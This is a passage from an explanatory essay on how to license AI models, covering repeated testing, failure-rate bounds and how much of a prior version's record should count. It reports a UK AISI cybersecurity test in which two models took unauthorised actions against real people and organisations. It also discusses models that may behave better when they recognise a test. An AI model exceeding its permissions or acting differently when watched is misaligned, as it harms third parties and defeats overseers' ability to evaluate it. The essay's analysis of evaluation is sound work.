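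Even with good questions, one attempt at each is not enough, because a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would answer a question correctly five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time. A second model that always missed the same 3 per cent of questions would still get the other 97 per cent right all five times. Both would score about 97 per cent on a single try, so examiners can tell them apart only by repeating the questions. Medical exams rarely repeat questions, so it is hard to know how doctors would compare.

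The highest-scoring model may not be the most reliable. *SO-Arena* (2026) measured reliability partly by whether a model kept its answer when researchers changed the order of the options. The two most reliable of its 18 models ranked sixth and eighth for performance. A licence that required only a median exam score could therefore favour a less reliable model.

### Models that recognise a test

Pilots may be more careful when an examiner is watching, and a model may also behave differently if it detects a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted against real people and organisations without permission during a cybersecurity test. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's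 Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm and said the conditions did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5.

Those figures do not show whether the models recognised that their targets were real. A later version that attacked less often in the same test might be safer, or might only be better at detecting tests. To tell which, examiners need evidence from situations a model cannot easily distinguish from real work.

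A model could also do real damage if it mistakes real work for a test. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet.

Records of ordinary use offer a way around this problem, as flight data do for pilots. Developers can search these records on a scale no medical board could match. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts for similar incidents, and it found none as severe as the four already known. But a Claude model reviewing another Claude model's work may share its blind spots, so people should also check a random sample.

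### How many clean tests are enough?

Even if a model never fails a test, it might still have a small failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 - p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

For small values of p, this gives:

p ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
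|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. After fixing the fault, the developer cannot count a rerun of the same questions, because the fix may work only on those questions.

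Pilots never come close to this standard. By the same reasoning, a pilot who has passed ten checks in a row could still have a 26 per cent chance of failing the next. Regulators accept so few checks because they know a lot about people. For example, a pilot who can land safely with one engine can almost certainly land with two. It is harder to predict one of a model's abilities from another, and a model can pass a difficult exam but fail a question that most people find easy. This weakens the case for licensing models on their scores in exams written for humans.

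The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real work. Suppose a developer writes 300 scenarios and makes 100 variants of each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of tests is:

30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 1,440

The plausible failure rate is then about one in 480, more than 20 times the rate the developer hoped to rule out. Test recognition has a similar effect. If a model recognised 27,000 of the 30,000 tests and behaved well on them only for that reason, the other 3,000 would rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000. The developer might not know which tests the model had recognised.

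A single clinic with 20 patients a day would take 1,500 working days to see 30,000 patients. Three hundred such clinics would take five days, although a serious fault could then harm patients in all of them. If the developer updated the model every month, the single clinic would never finish testing any version.

### How much of the old version's record should count?

If every update wiped out a model's record, developers would rarely have enough evidence for rare failures. If the whole record always carried over, a dangerous new version could inherit the trust that a safe one had earned. A regulator could instead give the old version's results partial credit. If the old version had m clean cases, the new one has n, and each old case counts for a fraction w of a new one, the limit becomes:

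3 / (n + w × m)

Suppose the old version handled 100,000 cases without a serious failure and the new one has passed 3,000 tests.

| Credit for each old case | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,300 |
| 27% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Full | 1 in 34,000 |

The credit affects the result more than the new tests do, so the developer should have to justify it. Showing that the model was retrained only a little is not enough, because researchers have changed models' behaviour widely by training them on a few thousand examples.

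A better justification would come from running both versions on the same past cases. If the new version would have taken the same action in 99,500 of the 100,000 cases, the old results are good evidence about those, and clinicians can concentrate on the other 500. This works well for a model that reads scans but less well for a chatbot, because one different question to a patient can lead to a completely different conversation. The comparison also can't show how the new version would handle a kind of case that the old one never received.

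The developer's record with past updates also helps to estimate the risk of a new one. Suppose one in ten past updates introduced a serious fault. Before any testing, a new version has a 10 per cent chance of having one, however good the old version was. If such a fault causes a failure in one case in 200, passing 1,000 tests cuts that chance to less than 0.1 per cent. If it causes a failure in only one case in 5,000, passing the same tests cuts the chance only to about 8 per cent. A moderate number of new tests can therefore rule out a fault that causes frequent failures, but not one that causes rare and dangerous failures.

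Until there is more evidence, a hospital could limit the new version of an AI system to low-risk work and widen its role in stages, much as supervision eases for a pilot recovering from addiction.

Bad results should carry over from one version of a model to the next more readily than good ones. If the old version gave some patients a dangerous dose, the hospital should assume the new one will too until the developer shows otherwise. The public list that Bressman and colleagues propose would help if it linked each model to its predecessors. Without those links, a developer could leave a bad record behind by giving the next version a new name, much as Christopher Duntsch did by moving to another hospital.
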